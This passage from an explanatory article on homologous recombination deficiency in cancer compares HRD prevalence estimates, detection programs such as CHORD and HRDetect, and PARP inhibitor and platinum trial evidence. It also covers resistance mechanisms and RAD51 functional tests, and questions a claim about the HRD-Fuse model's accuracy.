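|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 52% | 30% | 17% (all gynecologic) | 14% |
| Breast | 24% | 12% | 21% | 16% |
| Pancreatic | 7.3% | 13% | 20% (with bile duct) | – |
| Prostate | 5.6% | 13% | 9% | – |
| Upper gastrointestinal | – | – | 2% | – |
| Other | – | – | 1% | – |

The breast cancer rates differ by less than a factor of two, but the ovarian rates differ almost fourfold. Chance can't explain the ovarian gap, because the British study, *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures* by Everall, Tapinos and colleagues, included 454 ovarian tumors. Differences in the types of ovarian cancer and in how each team defined HRD are more likely reasons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that HRD is less common in metastatic breast and ovarian cancer because doctors test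 more of these patients' families for BRCA mutations, so they find the cancers earlier and prevent some from spreading. They also warn that the studies may have enrolled different kinds of patients.

In pancreatic cancer, the measured rate of HRD can vary widely with the type of tumor and the test. *A Novel HRD Signature Is Predictive of FOLFIRINOX Benefit in Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer* used a test called HRDsig and found HRD in 6.3% of 5,938 ductal adenocarcinomas, the usual form, but in 20% of 151 acinar cell carcinomas, a rare one. In *Supplementary biomarker testing in molecular tumor boards*, panel tests found HRD in one of 39 bile duct cancers and none of 14 pancreatic cancers. If the true rate were the 20% that the Weill Cornell team found, the chance of finding at most one case among these 53 cancers would be about 1 in 10,000.

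The panel tests used instability scores with a cutoff of 42 or 56, which may be too high for pancreatic cancer. Rempel, Kluck and colleagues (2022), in *Pan-cancer analysis of genomic scar patterns caused by homologous repair deficiency (HRD)*, looked for the cutoff that best separated tumors with BRCA loss from tumors with no relevant gene change. The best cutoff was 54 for ovarian cancer, 37 for pancreatic cancer and 21 for prostate cancer. A hospital that applied the usual cutoff of 42 to prostate tumors would miss many with BRCA loss that a lower cutoff would find without AI.

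### Tumors without a BRCA mutation

In the Weill Cornell study, 24% of HRD cases had no BRCA mutation. Other studies suggest that gene tests miss a larger share. *Genomic landscape and homologous recombination repair deficiency signature* reports that 7% of breast cancers had a BRCA or PALB2 mutation that would qualify a patient with metastatic disease for a PARP inhibitor, while 21% to 23% were positive on the HRDsig test. Of the pancreatic cancers that were positive on HRDsig, 37% had no change in any of 14 repair genes.

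This seems to conflict with *The Great Majority of Homologous Recombination Repair-Deficient Tumors* (2022), in which Štancl, Hamel and colleagues concluded that known causes explain nearly all HRD. They collected HRDetect and CHORD scores for 371 breast, 66 ovarian and 391 pancreatic cancers, then checked which tumors had lost both copies of a repair gene. For breast and ovarian cancer, they used only tumors with methylation data and counted a silenced copy as lost. At the usual cutoffs, 17 of the 156 tumors that CHORD flagged (11%) had no known cause of HRD, as did 42 of the 199 that HRDetect flagged (21%). Nguyen and colleagues had found no proven cause in about 40% of theirs.

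Methylation accounts for much of the gap between the two results. When Štancl and colleagues ignored their methylation data, the unexplained share of CHORD's ovarian cases rose from 15% to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues had no methylation data, so the results are mostly compatible. Silencing of BRCA1 by methylation is an established cause of HRD that gene sequencing misses.

Štancl and colleagues went further and chose a separate cutoff for each cancer, which brought the unexplained share down to 9% for CHORD and 12% for HRDetect. These figures need more caution because the researchers counted only tumors with a known cause as true cases. The best cutoff was therefore the one that excluded the most unexplained tumors without losing many explained ones. For HRDetect in ovarian cancer, the cutoff rose from 0.7 to 0.99, and the number of unexplained cases fell from 11 to two. Some of the nine excluded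 tumors were probably false alarms, since the original cutoff came from breast cancer. But if any had HRD from an undiscovered cause, this method would have excluded them too.

The study also provides the most direct evidence of what the programs miss. Of 163 tumors with a known cause of HRD, HRDetect missed six (4%). CHORD missed 24 (15%), including the same six. One pancreatic tumor that both programs missed had lost BRCA2 and PMS2, a gene needed for mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors. Both of its scores were near zero, presumably because losing mismatch repair had caused so many other mutations that those typical of HRD made up only a small share.

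CHORD missed 14 of the 55 pancreatic tumors with a known cause, and these made up more than half of its 24 misses. Lowering its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.13 reduced the 14 misses to six without adding any unexplained cases. A new model could therefore seem to find many tumors that CHORD misses, even if CHORD could find them too with a better cutoff. NUS doesn't name the tools it compared with HRD-Fuse or say what cutoffs it used.

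In breast, ovarian and pancreatic cancer, a new program has little room to improve on HRDetect among tumors whose defect has a known cause. It could find more cases only where the cause is unknown, and it's much harder to show that those extra cases are real.

### Lung and other cancers

Štancl and colleagues also had scores for 1,238 tumors of seven other types. Only five of these tumors, four prostate cancers and one bile duct cancer, had high scores from both programs and a known loss of BRCA1 or BRCA2. That was too few to choose cutoffs for the seven types.

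CHORD missed a larger share of cases in bile duct and lung cancer than elsewhere, though Nguyen and colleagues had few examples to test. They acknowledge that CHORD may underestimate HRD in the less commonly affected cancers. If it missed as many cases in those cancers as it found, another 46 patients would have HRD, and the overall rate would rise from 6% to 7%. The missed cases would be a "substantial proportion" of the cases in those cancers, at half, but less than 1% of all patients. That could still be a lot of people, because some of these cancers, such as lung cancer, are very common.

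Diossy, Sztupinszki and colleagues (2021), in *A subset of lung cancer cases shows robust signs*, explain why HRD is hard to detect in lung tumors. They analyzed whole genomes from 42 adenocarcinomas and 48 squamous cell carcinomas, the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer. The two squamous tumors that had lost BRCA2 had, as expected, the highest proportions of microhomology deletions and the most RS5 rearrangements in their group. But they didn't have unusually high levels of SBS3, the substitution signature of HRD, probably because smoking caused so many other substitutions.

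SBS3 may therefore be almost useless for detecting HRD in a smoker's lung tumor, even though HRDetect relies heavily on it. A model that learns to rely on deletions and rearrangements when smoking has obscured the substitutions could detect HRD that HRDetect misses. This is perhaps the best reason to expect a multiview model to help outside the usual cancers, though it would need to train on enough lung tumors with known HRD.

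Estimates of how many lung tumors have HRD depend heavily on the method. When Diossy and colleagues scaled HRDetect's features using the original breast tumors, only one of the 90 lung tumors passed the cutoff. When they used only lung tumors for scaling, eight of each type passed, so they estimated that fewer than 20% of each type have HRD. The larger number may partly reflect the scaling, because a tumor can score high just by standing out from other lung tumors, and some would do that even if none had HRD.

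They also calculated scores from more than 1,000 exomes, which suggested HRD in 16% of squamous tumors and 4% of adenocarcinomas. But exome and whole-genome scores for the same tumors agreed only moderately, and BRCA mutations weren't especially common in high-scoring tumors.

Some high scores seem to reflect real HRD. Among 67 lung cancer cell lines, the eight that scored above 0.7 were more sensitive to the PARP inhibitors olaparib and talazoparib. The researchers also looked for a patient with an exceptionally good response to platinum and found one with advanced squamous lung cancer who had gone more than 20 months without symptoms. The tumor had a high HRDetect score and had lost both working copies of BRCA2. Because this patient was chosen for a good response, the case can't show how common such tumors are. In the exome data, high-scoring patients did no better on platinum than others.

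The genomic instability score gives far higher estimates. Rempel and colleagues applied the cutoff of 42 to tumors in The Cancer Genome Atlas, which also supplied the 90 lung genomes. They classified 36% of lung adenocarcinomas and 51% of squamous tumors as having HRD. Published methods therefore give estimates from 2% (one tumor in 48) to 51% for squamous lung cancer.

### No reference standard

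No definitive test can show which of these differing estimates is right. Štancl and colleagues write that HRD has no "ground truth". Researchers who train a model therefore have to choose a substitute, usually either an instability score or the loss of BRCA1 and BRCA2, and each introduces its own errors.

The instability score partly reflects chromosome damage that has other causes. Rempel and colleagues calculated it for 8,847 tumors of 33 types, and 17.5% reached the cutoff, almost three times CHORD's rate. Only 9% of these high-scoring tumors had harmful changes in both copies of BRCA1 or BRCA2, and another 5% had BRCA1 methylation. In 23%, they found no relevant change in any of 142 repair genes. Among tumors with no such change, 68% of those with high scores had a TP53 mutation, compared with 24% of those with low scores. TP53 normally helps to stop cells with damaged DNA from dividing,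 so a tumor without it can accumulate damaged chromosomes even if homologous recombination works.

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Pan-cancer analysis of homologous recombination deficiency and homologous recombination repair–associated gene alterations*, found much the same in 9,262 patients in China, 13.7% of whom had a score of at least 42. In ovarian, breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer, tumors that had lost both copies of a BRCA gene scored clearly higher than those with no repair-gene changes. In lung, colorectal, stomach and endometrial cancer, tumors with no repair-gene changes scored as high as the others or slightly higher. In several cancers, tumors that had lost only TP53 scored higher than those that had lost only a repair gene. A model trained on these scores could therefore become very good at detecting TP53 loss and appear to find HRD in many new patients. Ren and colleagues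 also cite a Korean study that found HRD in 75% of 501 patients with various cancers, which is hard to reconcile with any of the whole-genome results.

BRCA loss is a cleaner label. CHORD was trained on 124 tumors with it. *Copy number alteration features in pan-cancer homologous recombination deficiency prediction and biology* trained its model on 130, plus 1,340 tumors with no inactivating mutation in a known repair gene. But if nobody has measured methylation, a tumor with silenced BRCA1 can be labeled repair-proficient. The model is then trained to treat some tumors with all the marks of HRD as not having it.

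Wrong labels also distort the evaluation. When Štancl and colleagues ignored methylation when labeling the ovarian cancers, CHORD's AUC fell from 0.987 to 0.873 and HRDetect's from 0.987 to 0.828. The predictions were the same, but the new labels turned some correct positives into false positives.

BRCA status can also suggest a repair defect that a tumor doesn't have. *Insights into BRCA Cancer Predisposition from Integrated Germline and Somatic Analyses* argues that doctors are wrong to assume that an inherited BRCA mutation caused a patient's cancer. In one of the squamous lung cancers that Diossy and colleagues examined, the patient had inherited a harmful BRCA2 mutation, but the tumor had lost the damaged copy and kept the healthy one. Even when a tumor keeps the damaged copy, damage to only one copy is weak evidence of a repair defect. Rempel and colleagues found that the instability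 score distinguished tumors with both BRCA copies disabled from tumors with no relevant changes (AUC 0.89), but did barely better than guessing for tumors with one damaged copy (AUC 0.53).

If HRD-Fuse flags a tumor that CHORD doesn't, the disagreement alone isn't enough to establish whether the tumor has HRD. Finding a cause afterward is good evidence that it does, and this is how HRDetect led researchers to BRCA losses they had overlooked. Most of CHORD's cases without a proven cause had one damaged copy of a repair gene, and these occurred in much the same cancers as the explained cases. Random false alarms should be spread more evenly across cancers, so many of these tumors probably do have HRD. Functional tests are another way to check, and *Functional RECAP (REpair CAPacity) assay identifies homologous recombination deficiency* suggests that DNA-based programs may miss some cases altogether.

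### False alarms when HRD is rare

Even a small false-positive rate can cause trouble in cancers where few tumors have HRD. If $p$ is the share of tumors with HRD, $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of flagged tumors that really have HRD is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The table applies the upper limits of CHORD's estimated error rates (2% false positives and 6% missed cases) to 10,000 tumors. It uses three rates of HRD: 1%, as in many less commonly affected cancers; 6%, as in CHORD's whole survey; and 52%, as in the survey's primary ovarian cancers.

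| | 1% have HRD | 6% have HRD | 52% have HRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors with HRD | 100 | 600 | 5,200 |
| Correctly flagged | 94 | 564 | 4,888 |
| Missed | 6 | 36 | 312 |
| Wrongly flagged | 198 | 188 | 96 |
| Share of flagged tumors that have HRD | 32% | 75% | 98% |

The program is equally accurate in all three columns, but a positive result is nearly certain to be correct in ovarian cancer and more likely to be wrong than right where only 1% of tumors have HRD. A false-positive rate of 1% could produce the Weill Cornell team's 1% rate in "other" cancers even if none of those tumors had HRD.

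CHORD's real false-positive rate is probably below 2%. At 2%, CHORD would have wrongly flagged nearly 100 of the 5,122 patients, more than three-quarters of its 126 cases without a proven cause. Methylation alone probably explains too many of those 126 cases for so many to be false positives. The error rates also vary between cancers, and the sensitivity figure is clearly too high for pancreatic cancer, where CHORD missed a quarter of the tumors with a known cause.

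In the example where 1% of tumors have HRD, a model that found all 100 cases instead of 94 would help six more patients per 10,000. If it did so through a more lenient cutoff that raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 3%, it would also add 99 false alarms. For three-quarters of its positive results to be correct, a model with CHORD's sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. Confirming a rate that low would require testing many tumors. In a test on 100 repair-proficient lung cancers, a program with a 2% rate would have about a 13% chance of producing no false alarms, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the rate was as low as 0.3%.

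## Does finding the defect predict whether treatment will work?

The best evidence that finding HRD helps doctors choose a treatment comes from ovarian cancer. One large trial found that olaparib, a PARP inhibitor, greatly delayed relapse in patients whose tumors tested positive for HRD and did not delay it in those whose tumors tested negative. The evidence for platinum chemotherapy is weaker. Patients with HRD often do well on it, but few studies can show whether they would have done as well on another drug.

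### Prognostic and predictive markers

A prognostic marker separates patients who will do well from those who will do badly, whatever treatment they get. Many prognostic markers are also predictive, meaning that they separate patients who gain a lot from a particular treatment from those who gain little.

Suppose patients with a marker live for 60 months on a new drug and patients without it live for 30. If the figures on the old drug are also 60 and 30, the marker is purely prognostic, and the new drug is no better than the old one for either group. If the figures on the old drug are 40 and 30, the marker is also predictive, because only patients with it live longer on the new drug. A study that gives everyone the new drug would find 60 and 30 months in both cases.

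OncLive's *First-Line Niraparib Maintenance Yields Longer PFS in HRD-Positive vs HRD-Negative* (2026) describes a study in which doctors in Rome gave the PARP inhibitor niraparib to 40 patients with advanced ovarian cancer after surgery and platinum chemotherapy. The 20 patients with HRD-positive tumors went a median of 54 months before relapse or death, compared with 14 months for the 20 with HRD-negative tumors. Because all the patients received niraparib, the study can't show how much of this difference was due to the drug.

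Part of such a gap can appear without the drug. In the placebo group of PRIMA, a much larger trial of niraparib, HRD-positive patients went 11.2 months before relapse or death, compared with 5.4 months for HRD-negative patients.

To tell the two kinds of marker apart, researchers need to assign patients to treatments at random and measure the marker in every group. They can then estimate the treatment's effect separately in patients with and without the marker, and compare the two estimates. They can test for the marker later, using stored samples, as long as most patients have one.

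Random assignment matters because otherwise doctors decide who gets the drug. *Functional biomarkers complementing static BRCA/HRD testing for dynamic PARP inhibitor therapy* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a group of patients with repair-proficient tumors in ordinary care who relapsed sooner with a PARP inhibitor (12.7 months) than without one (15.2 months). The drug may not have helped them, or doctors may have given it to the patients they were most worried about.

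Randomizing only patients who have the marker isn't enough either. SOLO1, a trial of olaparib, enrolled only ovarian cancer patients with BRCA mutations. It showed that the drug works for them, but not whether it works equally well for patients without the mutations.

### PARP inhibitors in ovarian cancer

Two randomized trials have results by HRD status after more than five years of follow-up. Both tested maintenance treatment, which patients take after chemotherapy to delay a relapse. They enrolled only patients whose cancer had responded to platinum, and they measured HRD with Myriad's myChoice test.

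*Olaparib plus bevacizumab first-line maintenance in ovarian cancer* (Ray-Coquard, Leary and colleagues, 2023) describes PAOLA-1, a trial in which all 806 patients received bevacizumab, a drug that blocks blood vessel growth. Two-thirds also took olaparib for up to two years, and the rest took a placebo. *Niraparib first-line maintenance therapy in patients with newly diagnosed advanced ovarian cancer* (Monk, Barretina-Ginesta and colleagues, 2024) covers PRIMA, in which 733 patients took either niraparib or a placebo.

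| Trial and HRD result | Patients | Median months to relapse or death, drug vs. placebo | Hazard ratio for relapse or death (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAOLA-1, positive | 387 | 46.8 vs. 17.6 | 0.41 (0.32–0.54) | 0.62 (0.45–0.85) |
| PAOLA-1, negative | 277 | 16.6 vs. 16.2 | 1.01 (0.77–1.33) | 1.19 (0.88–1.63) |
| PRIMA, positive | 373 | 24.5 vs. 11.2 | 0.51 (0.40–0.66) | 0.95 (0.70–1.29) |
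| PRIMA, negative | 249 | 8.4 vs. 5.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.89) | 0.93 (0.69–1.26) |

A low hazard ratio in HRD-positive patients shows that the drug works for them. HRD is predictive only if that ratio differs from the one in HRD-negative patients, and dividing the first by the second measures the difference. For relapse or death in PAOLA-1, the result is 0.41/1.01, or about 0.41. A result of 1 would mean that HRD status made no difference to the drug's effect.

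The published intervals are enough to work out roughly how certain this is. The standard error of each hazard ratio's logarithm is the width of its interval on the log scale divided by 3.92, which gives 0.133 for the positive group and 0.139 for the negative one. The two groups contain different patients, so the errors combine as

$$s=\sqrt{0.133^2+0.139^2}=0.193$$

and the 95% interval for the ratio is

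$$e^{-0.90\,\pm\,1.96\times 0.193}\approx 0.28 \text{ to } 0.59$$

This is far from 1. The same calculation for death gives a ratio of 0.52, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.81. So HRD was clearly predictive in PAOLA-1. It was hardly prognostic for relapse, because patients on placebo relapsed at about the same time whatever their HRD result.

PAOLA-1 also provides good evidence for looking beyond the BRCA genes. It included 152 patients who tested positive without a BRCA mutation, and a BRCA test alone would have missed them. Among these patients, 41% of those on olaparib were alive without a relapse after five years, compared with 15% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.47, nearly the same as the 0.45 for patients with a mutation. Their hazard ratio for death was 0.71, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 1.13, so it is likely but not certain that olaparib helped them live longer.

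The PAOLA-1 results call for some caution. The analyses by HRD status were exploratory, and olaparib didn't significantly lengthen life across all patients in the trial. The test gave no usable result for 142 patients. Ray-Coquard and colleagues also had no group on olaparib alone, so they couldn't tell how much the benefit depended on bevacizumab.

PRIMA's results are harder to interpret. Niraparib delayed relapse in both groups, and the ratio of the two hazard ratios is 0.76, with an interval from about 0.52 to 1.12. That interval includes 1, so by this measure HRD might not be predictive at all. But HRD-positive patients gained 13 months before relapse, and HRD-negative patients only three. After five years, 35% of HRD-positive patients on niraparib were free of relapse, compared with 16% on the placebo. For HRD-negative patients, the figures were 8% and 7%. The months gained matter more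 than the ratio to a patient deciding whether to take the drug, because cutting the relapse rate by a third adds little time when nearly everyone relapses within months.

Niraparib may have helped some HRD-negative patients because everyone in PRIMA had already responded to platinum. Some of them probably had a repair weakness that myChoice didn't detect.

Neither group in PRIMA lived longer on niraparib. One possible reason is that 48% of the HRD-positive patients on placebo took a PARP inhibitor later, compared with 16% of those on niraparib. Monk and colleagues tried three statistical methods to correct for this in patients with BRCA mutations. The hazard ratio for death fell from 0.94 to between 0.77 and 0.89, but all three confidence intervals were wide and included 1. Later use of these drugs can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as common in PAOLA-1, where HRD-positive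 patients on olaparib did live longer. PRIMA's patients also had a higher risk of relapse and didn't get bevacizumab in the trial. Monk and colleagues advise against comparing the trials directly.

NOVA, an earlier trial of niraparib, had a similar outcome in patients who had already relapsed. *Personalized Systemic Therapies in Hereditary Cancer Syndromes* reports that niraparib delayed the next relapse from 3.8 to 12.9 months in HRD-positive patients and also helped HRD-negative patients. HRD-positive patients lived a median of 37.3 months on niraparib and 41.4 months on placebo.

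Side effects are a good reason not to give the drug to people who gain little from it. In PRIMA, 74% of patients on niraparib had a severe side effect, compared with 24% on the placebo. OncLive reports that in June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration limited niraparib's use as a first maintenance treatment to HRD-positive ovarian cancer. *Health-related quality of life in patients with newly diagnosed advanced ovarian cancer* says that PAOLA-1 led to the approval of olaparib with bevacizumab, also for HRD-positive patients.

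All of this evidence comes from tumors that myChoice classifies as positive. If a whole-genome program flags a tumor that myChoice doesn't, the patient belongs to the group that, as a whole, gained nothing from olaparib in PAOLA-1. The patient may be one of the few in that group who would benefit, but the trial results can't confirm this.

### Platinum against another drug

PAOLA-1 and PRIMA can't show whether HRD predicts a benefit from platinum, because every patient had already received it. Testing that requires a trial in which some patients get platinum and others get a different drug.

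The TNT trial, which Tutt, Tovey and colleagues published in 2018, compared carboplatin with docetaxel, which kills cells by interfering with cell division, in patients with advanced breast cancer. Patients with an inherited BRCA mutation responded better to carboplatin than to docetaxel, so the mutation was predictive. Patients with a high HRD score did not respond better to carboplatin.

The difference has several possible explanations. Some high scores come from chromosome damage caused by something other than HRD, such as TP53 loss. Other tumors may have had HRD when the damage occurred but no longer had it by the trial. The score also misses some patients who could benefit. *Functional RECAP (REpair CAPacity) assay identifies homologous recombination deficiency* cites TNT among the evidence that many patients who benefited from PARP inhibitors or platinum had tested negative on Myriad's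 test.

TNT doesn't rule out that a better method of analyzing the marks HRD leaves in DNA could predict whether treatment will work. HRDetect and CHORD rely heavily on microhomology deletions, which are more specific to HRD than large copy-number changes. But even if a program detects BRCA loss more accurately than the HRD score, its ability to predict treatment benefit still needs to be tested by comparing the treatment with another drug.

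### HRProfiler

Abbasi and colleagues tested HRProfiler on three groups of treated patients. It uses six features, and four of them count toward HRD:

- loss of heterozygosity in regions of 1 to 40 megabases
- deletions of at least five letters with microhomology
- regions of 10 to 40 megabases with three to nine copies, including both parents' versions
- changes from C to G before a T

The other two features count against HRD. One is the share of mutations that change C to T before a G, which are common in repair-proficient tumors. The other is the share of the genome in stretches longer than 40 megabases that have two to four copies and keep both parents' versions, a sign of stable chromosomes. HRDetect has no such features.

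HRProfiler combines the features with a linear support vector machine. Like HRDetect, it adds up weighted features, but its weights are set to leave as wide a gap as possible between the training tumors with HRD and those without. The whole-genome version was trained on 131 breast tumors with HRD and 240 without.

The table gives hazard ratios comparing patients whose tumors a program classified as having HRD with the other patients. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

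| Patients and data | Treatment | HRProfiler | HRDetect | BRCA status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 triple-negative breast cancers, whole genomes | Chemotherapy after surgery | 0.40 (P = 0.021) | 0.42 (P = 0.020) | Not significant |
| The same 145, exome regions only | Same | 0.38 (P = 0.02) | 0.54 (P = 0.092) | Same as above |
| 25 ovarian cancers, exomes | Olaparib and buparlisib | 0.25 (P = 0.037) | 0.32 (P = 0.056) | Almost the same as HRProfiler |
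| 32 ovarian cancers, exomes | Platinum | 0.23 (P = 0.016) | Not significant | Not significant |

With whole genomes, HRProfiler and HRDetect separated the breast cancer patients equally well, and CHORD's results were almost identical to HRDetect's. HRProfiler did better only on the exome data. Abbasi and colleagues also retrained HRDetect to work on exomes without rearrangements, but it did no better (0.62, P = 0.18).

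The hazard ratios make the ovarian results look more impressive than they are. The 25 patients came from an early trial that combined olaparib with buparlisib, a drug that blocks a growth signal, so the result isn't for a PARP inhibitor alone. BRCA defects predicted these patients' outcomes almost as well as HRProfiler did. HRProfiler therefore added little to a gene test here, although a modest improvement would have been hard to detect with 25 patients.

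HRProfiler predicted death from the cancer better than BRCA status did in the 32 patients who had received platinum. These patients came from the same public collection as the tumors used to train its ovarian version, although Abbasi and colleagues had kept them out of the training. Patients from a new hospital would be a harder test. Death from the cancer also depends on every treatment a patient receives, not only on platinum.

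None of the three groups had a randomized comparison with another treatment, so the results can't show whether HRProfiler is prognostic, predictive or both. Comparing the treated breast cancer patients with the 50 in the data who had no chemotherapy wouldn't have shown this either, because doctors often withhold chemotherapy from patients who are frail or have a low risk of relapse.

### Platinum in digestive and chest cancers

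HRD-Fuse is supposed to be most useful in cancers other than breast and ovarian, but there is little evidence on treatment in those cancers. One of the few whole-genome studies is *Homologous recombination deficiency signatures in gastrointestinal and thoracic cancers* by Tsang, Csizmok and colleagues (2023). They sequenced advanced tumors from 223 patients in British Columbia, 154 with digestive cancers and 69 with chest cancers, mostly lung. For metastatic disease, 105 of the digestive cancer patients and 48 of the chest cancer patients had received platinum chemotherapy, and the researchers compared how long patients stayed on it.

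| Marker in digestive cancers | Hazard ratio for stopping platinum (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| High SBS3 | 0.35 (0.14–0.91) |
| HRDetect positive | 0.34 (0.12–0.99) |
| CHORD positive | 0.44 (0.11–1.83) |
| High genomic instability score | No association (P = 0.99) |
| BRCA mutation | No association (P = 0.29) |

Tsang and colleagues conclude that SBS3 and HRDetect tracked time on platinum better than CHORD or the instability score. This is a fair reading for the score but not for CHORD. CHORD's estimate is close to HRDetect's, and its interval is wider mainly because it flagged only five patients with digestive cancers, compared with HRDetect's eight. One or two more patients could have changed which program seemed to work.

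The two programs also agreed less here than in breast cancer. At least one program flagged tumors in 12 patients, but both did so in only four of them. The programs still gave the same result for 96% of all 223 patients because most tumors were negative. High overall agreement is therefore not very reassuring in cancers where HRD is rare.

Some cases fit the idea that these programs can find patients whom a BRCA test would miss. One patient with lung cancer had lost BARD1, a partner of BRCA1, and stayed on carboplatin and gemcitabine for 34 months. HRDetect flagged the tumor but CHORD didn't. HRDetect also flagged two patients who had no known harmful change in a repair gene and stayed on platinum for 37 and 28 months. But remarkable cases are easy to find after the fact, and some patients without HRD also respond for a long time.

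In the chest cancers, neither SBS3 nor the instability score was significantly associated with time on platinum, and the programs flagged too few patients to analyze. High scores in these cancers were associated with high activity of RECQL5, a gene that limits RAD51 filaments. High RECQL5 activity could in principle cause HRD, but patients who had it didn't stay on platinum significantly longer. A tumor can apparently have damaged chromosomes and a plausible cause for the damage without being especially sensitive to platinum.

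Time on treatment is an imperfect measure of response, because patients also stop when side effects become too severe. None of the markers was associated with how long patients with digestive cancers lived. About two-thirds of the patients who received platinum had already been treated with it before the biopsy, so some of their tumors may have become resistant by then.

### How a tumor with the marks can resist

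A tumor that regains homologous recombination keeps the mutations it acquired while that repair process was defective. A program that counts those mutations will still report HRD, even though the tumor no longer has the weakness that the drugs exploit.

The best-known way for a tumor to regain DNA repair is a reversion mutation, a second mutation that undoes the effect of the first. Cells read a gene's letters in groups of three, so losing two letters shifts every group after the gap. For example, if THE OLD CAT ATE THE RAT loses the letters L and D, it becomes THE OCA TAT ETH ERA T. If it then loses the first A as well, it becomes THE OCT ATE THE RAT. One word is still wrong, but everything after it makes sense again. A BRCA protein with a small error like this may work well enough to repair DNA.

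Treatment favors cells with a reversion, a mutation that restores BRCA, because it kills the others. Wu and colleagues report BRCA reversions in 26% of patients whose cancer had progressed after a PARP inhibitor or platinum. Reversions were more common in BRCA2 than in BRCA1. In a large group of Chinese patients, 58% of the deletions that caused reversions had microhomology at their edges. So the error-prone repair that a tumor relies on after losing BRCA can also produce the mutation that restores BRCA.

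The cause of HRD affects how long it lasts. A tumor that has lost a whole gene can't get it back through a small mutation, but methylation can be reversed without changing the DNA sequence. Wu and colleagues describe human ovarian tumors, grown in mice, in which methylation had silenced RAD51C. The tumors were sensitive to PARP inhibitors, but during treatment some lost the methylation on one copy of the gene, which was enough to make them resistant.

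A tumor can also regain some homologous recombination while its original BRCA defect remains, for example when a cell without BRCA1 loses 53BP1. And it can resist platinum without regaining homologous recombination if its other repair pathways are very good at removing platinum from its DNA.

Sequencing a new sample can reveal a reversion, but only if someone checks the gene itself. A reversion is one small mutation among thousands, so it would have almost no effect on the output of a program that uses whole-genome totals.

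A program can also miss a repair defect that arose recently. A tumor that just lost BRCA1 may be unable to repair its DNA but have too few of the typical mutations for the program to recognize. Its sample would test negative even though the drugs might work.

### Testing repair directly

Functional tests avoid this problem by checking whether cells can currently repair DNA. Most detect RAD51 foci, the clusters of RAD51 that form at broken DNA. A cell that can't load RAD51 doesn't form these foci.

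The RECAP test uses fresh tumor tissue. Laboratory staff irradiate the tissue to break its DNA, then stain it for RAD51 and for geminin, a protein that marks cells that are copying their DNA or have finished copying it. Only these cells have the new copy that homologous recombination needs. The staff examine at least 30 of these cells and count a cell as positive if it has five or more RAD51 foci. The tumor is deficient if fewer than 20% of the cells are positive, proficient if more than 50% are, and intermediate otherwise.

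In the RECAP study, researchers compared RECAP with DNA-based tests in 71 breast cancers, a group they had chosen to include many with HRD. RECAP classified all 15 tumors that had lost both copies of a BRCA gene as deficient or intermediate. It disagreed with CHORD on 16 of the 53 tumors that had results from both tests. In 15 of those 16, only RECAP indicated a defect.

Regained repair can't explain those 15 disagreements, because it would produce the opposite pattern, in which CHORD finds the marks and RECAP finds working repair. Only one tumor fit it. That tumor had an inherited BRCA2 mutation, and the researchers suggest it may have lost BRCA2 function and then recovered it. Disagreement was also about as common in primary tumors (31%) as in metastases (28%), although metastases have usually had more treatment.

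One of the 15 had lost both copies of BRCA2, and CHORD probably missed it because tumor DNA had contaminated the normal sample used for comparison. Eleven had no BRCA defect, and the researchers found no loss of other repair genes to explain the result. Many of the tumors that RECAP alone identified had few mutations of any kind. They may have a form of HRD that doesn't leave the marks the programs learned to recognize from tumors lacking BRCA1 or BRCA2.

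RECAP could also be wrong about them. It uses a lack of foci as a sign of HRD, so a failed stain can look like a positive result. The researchers guarded against this by repeating the stain, checking that the radiation had broken the DNA, and looking for foci in normal cells in the same sample. But they had no data on how these patients responded to treatment, which would be the best evidence of which test was right.

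A simpler version of the test uses preserved tissue and relies on damage already present in the tumor. This makes it practical for ordinary hospitals, and some studies have compared it with patients' responses. Wu and colleagues cite these results:

- In 103 human tumors growing in mice, RAD51 foci correctly predicted the response to a PARP inhibitor 95% of the time, compared with 71% for DNA-based HRD tests and 67% for mutations in repair genes.
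- In a trial with 155 ovarian cancer patients, those with few foci responded more often to platinum before surgery and went longer without a relapse. Patients with BRCA mutations but many foci responded unusually badly.
- In 34 pairs of samples from before and after chemotherapy, the RAD51 result changed in 44%.

The second result is the most useful for doctors, because a gene test would have marked those BRCA patients as good candidates for platinum. The third suggests that an old sample may not reliably predict whether the next treatment will work, although some of the changes could be measurement error. When four laboratories scored the same slides, their percentages typically differed by 14 to 18 points. Studies also use different cutoffs.

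Foci tests may be most helpful when the DNA result is borderline. About a fifth of ovarian cancer patients have genomic instability scores between 33 and 50, close to the cutoff of 42. Wu and colleagues report that patients in this range with few RAD51 foci benefited from PARP inhibitors about as much as patients with high scores, while those with many foci did about as well as repair-proficient patients.

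Even a perfect RAD51 test wouldn't predict every response. Foci show that a cell has loaded RAD51, but not that it can finish the repair. They also don't measure how well the cell removes platinum from its DNA.

Doctors can sometimes measure a tumor's response to platinum chemotherapy directly. KELIM measures how fast CA-125, a protein that many ovarian tumors release into the blood, falls during the first 100 days of treatment. In 476 patients who later took the PARP inhibitor rucaparib, those with a fast fall relapsed at about two-thirds the rate of the others, and the benefit extended to repair-proficient patients. KELIM can't help with the decision to start platinum, since the patient has to be on it already, but it provides information that an HRD result lacks.

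### "More than twice as accurate"

NUS says that fine-tuning HRD-Fuse to predict platinum response made it "more than twice as accurate as competing tools", but it doesn't name the measure or the tools. If the measure can't go above 100%, the competing tools must have scored below 50%.

That makes some measures unlikely. Accuracy usually means the share of patients for whom a prediction is correct. Predicting the more common outcome for every patient is correct at least half the time, so a tool with accuracy below 50% would be worse than no test. An AUC below 0.5 would also be worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.69 for DNA-based HRD tests at predicting the response to PARP inhibitors. If the competing tools did about as well for platinum, doubling their AUC would be impossible because an AUC cannot exceed 1.

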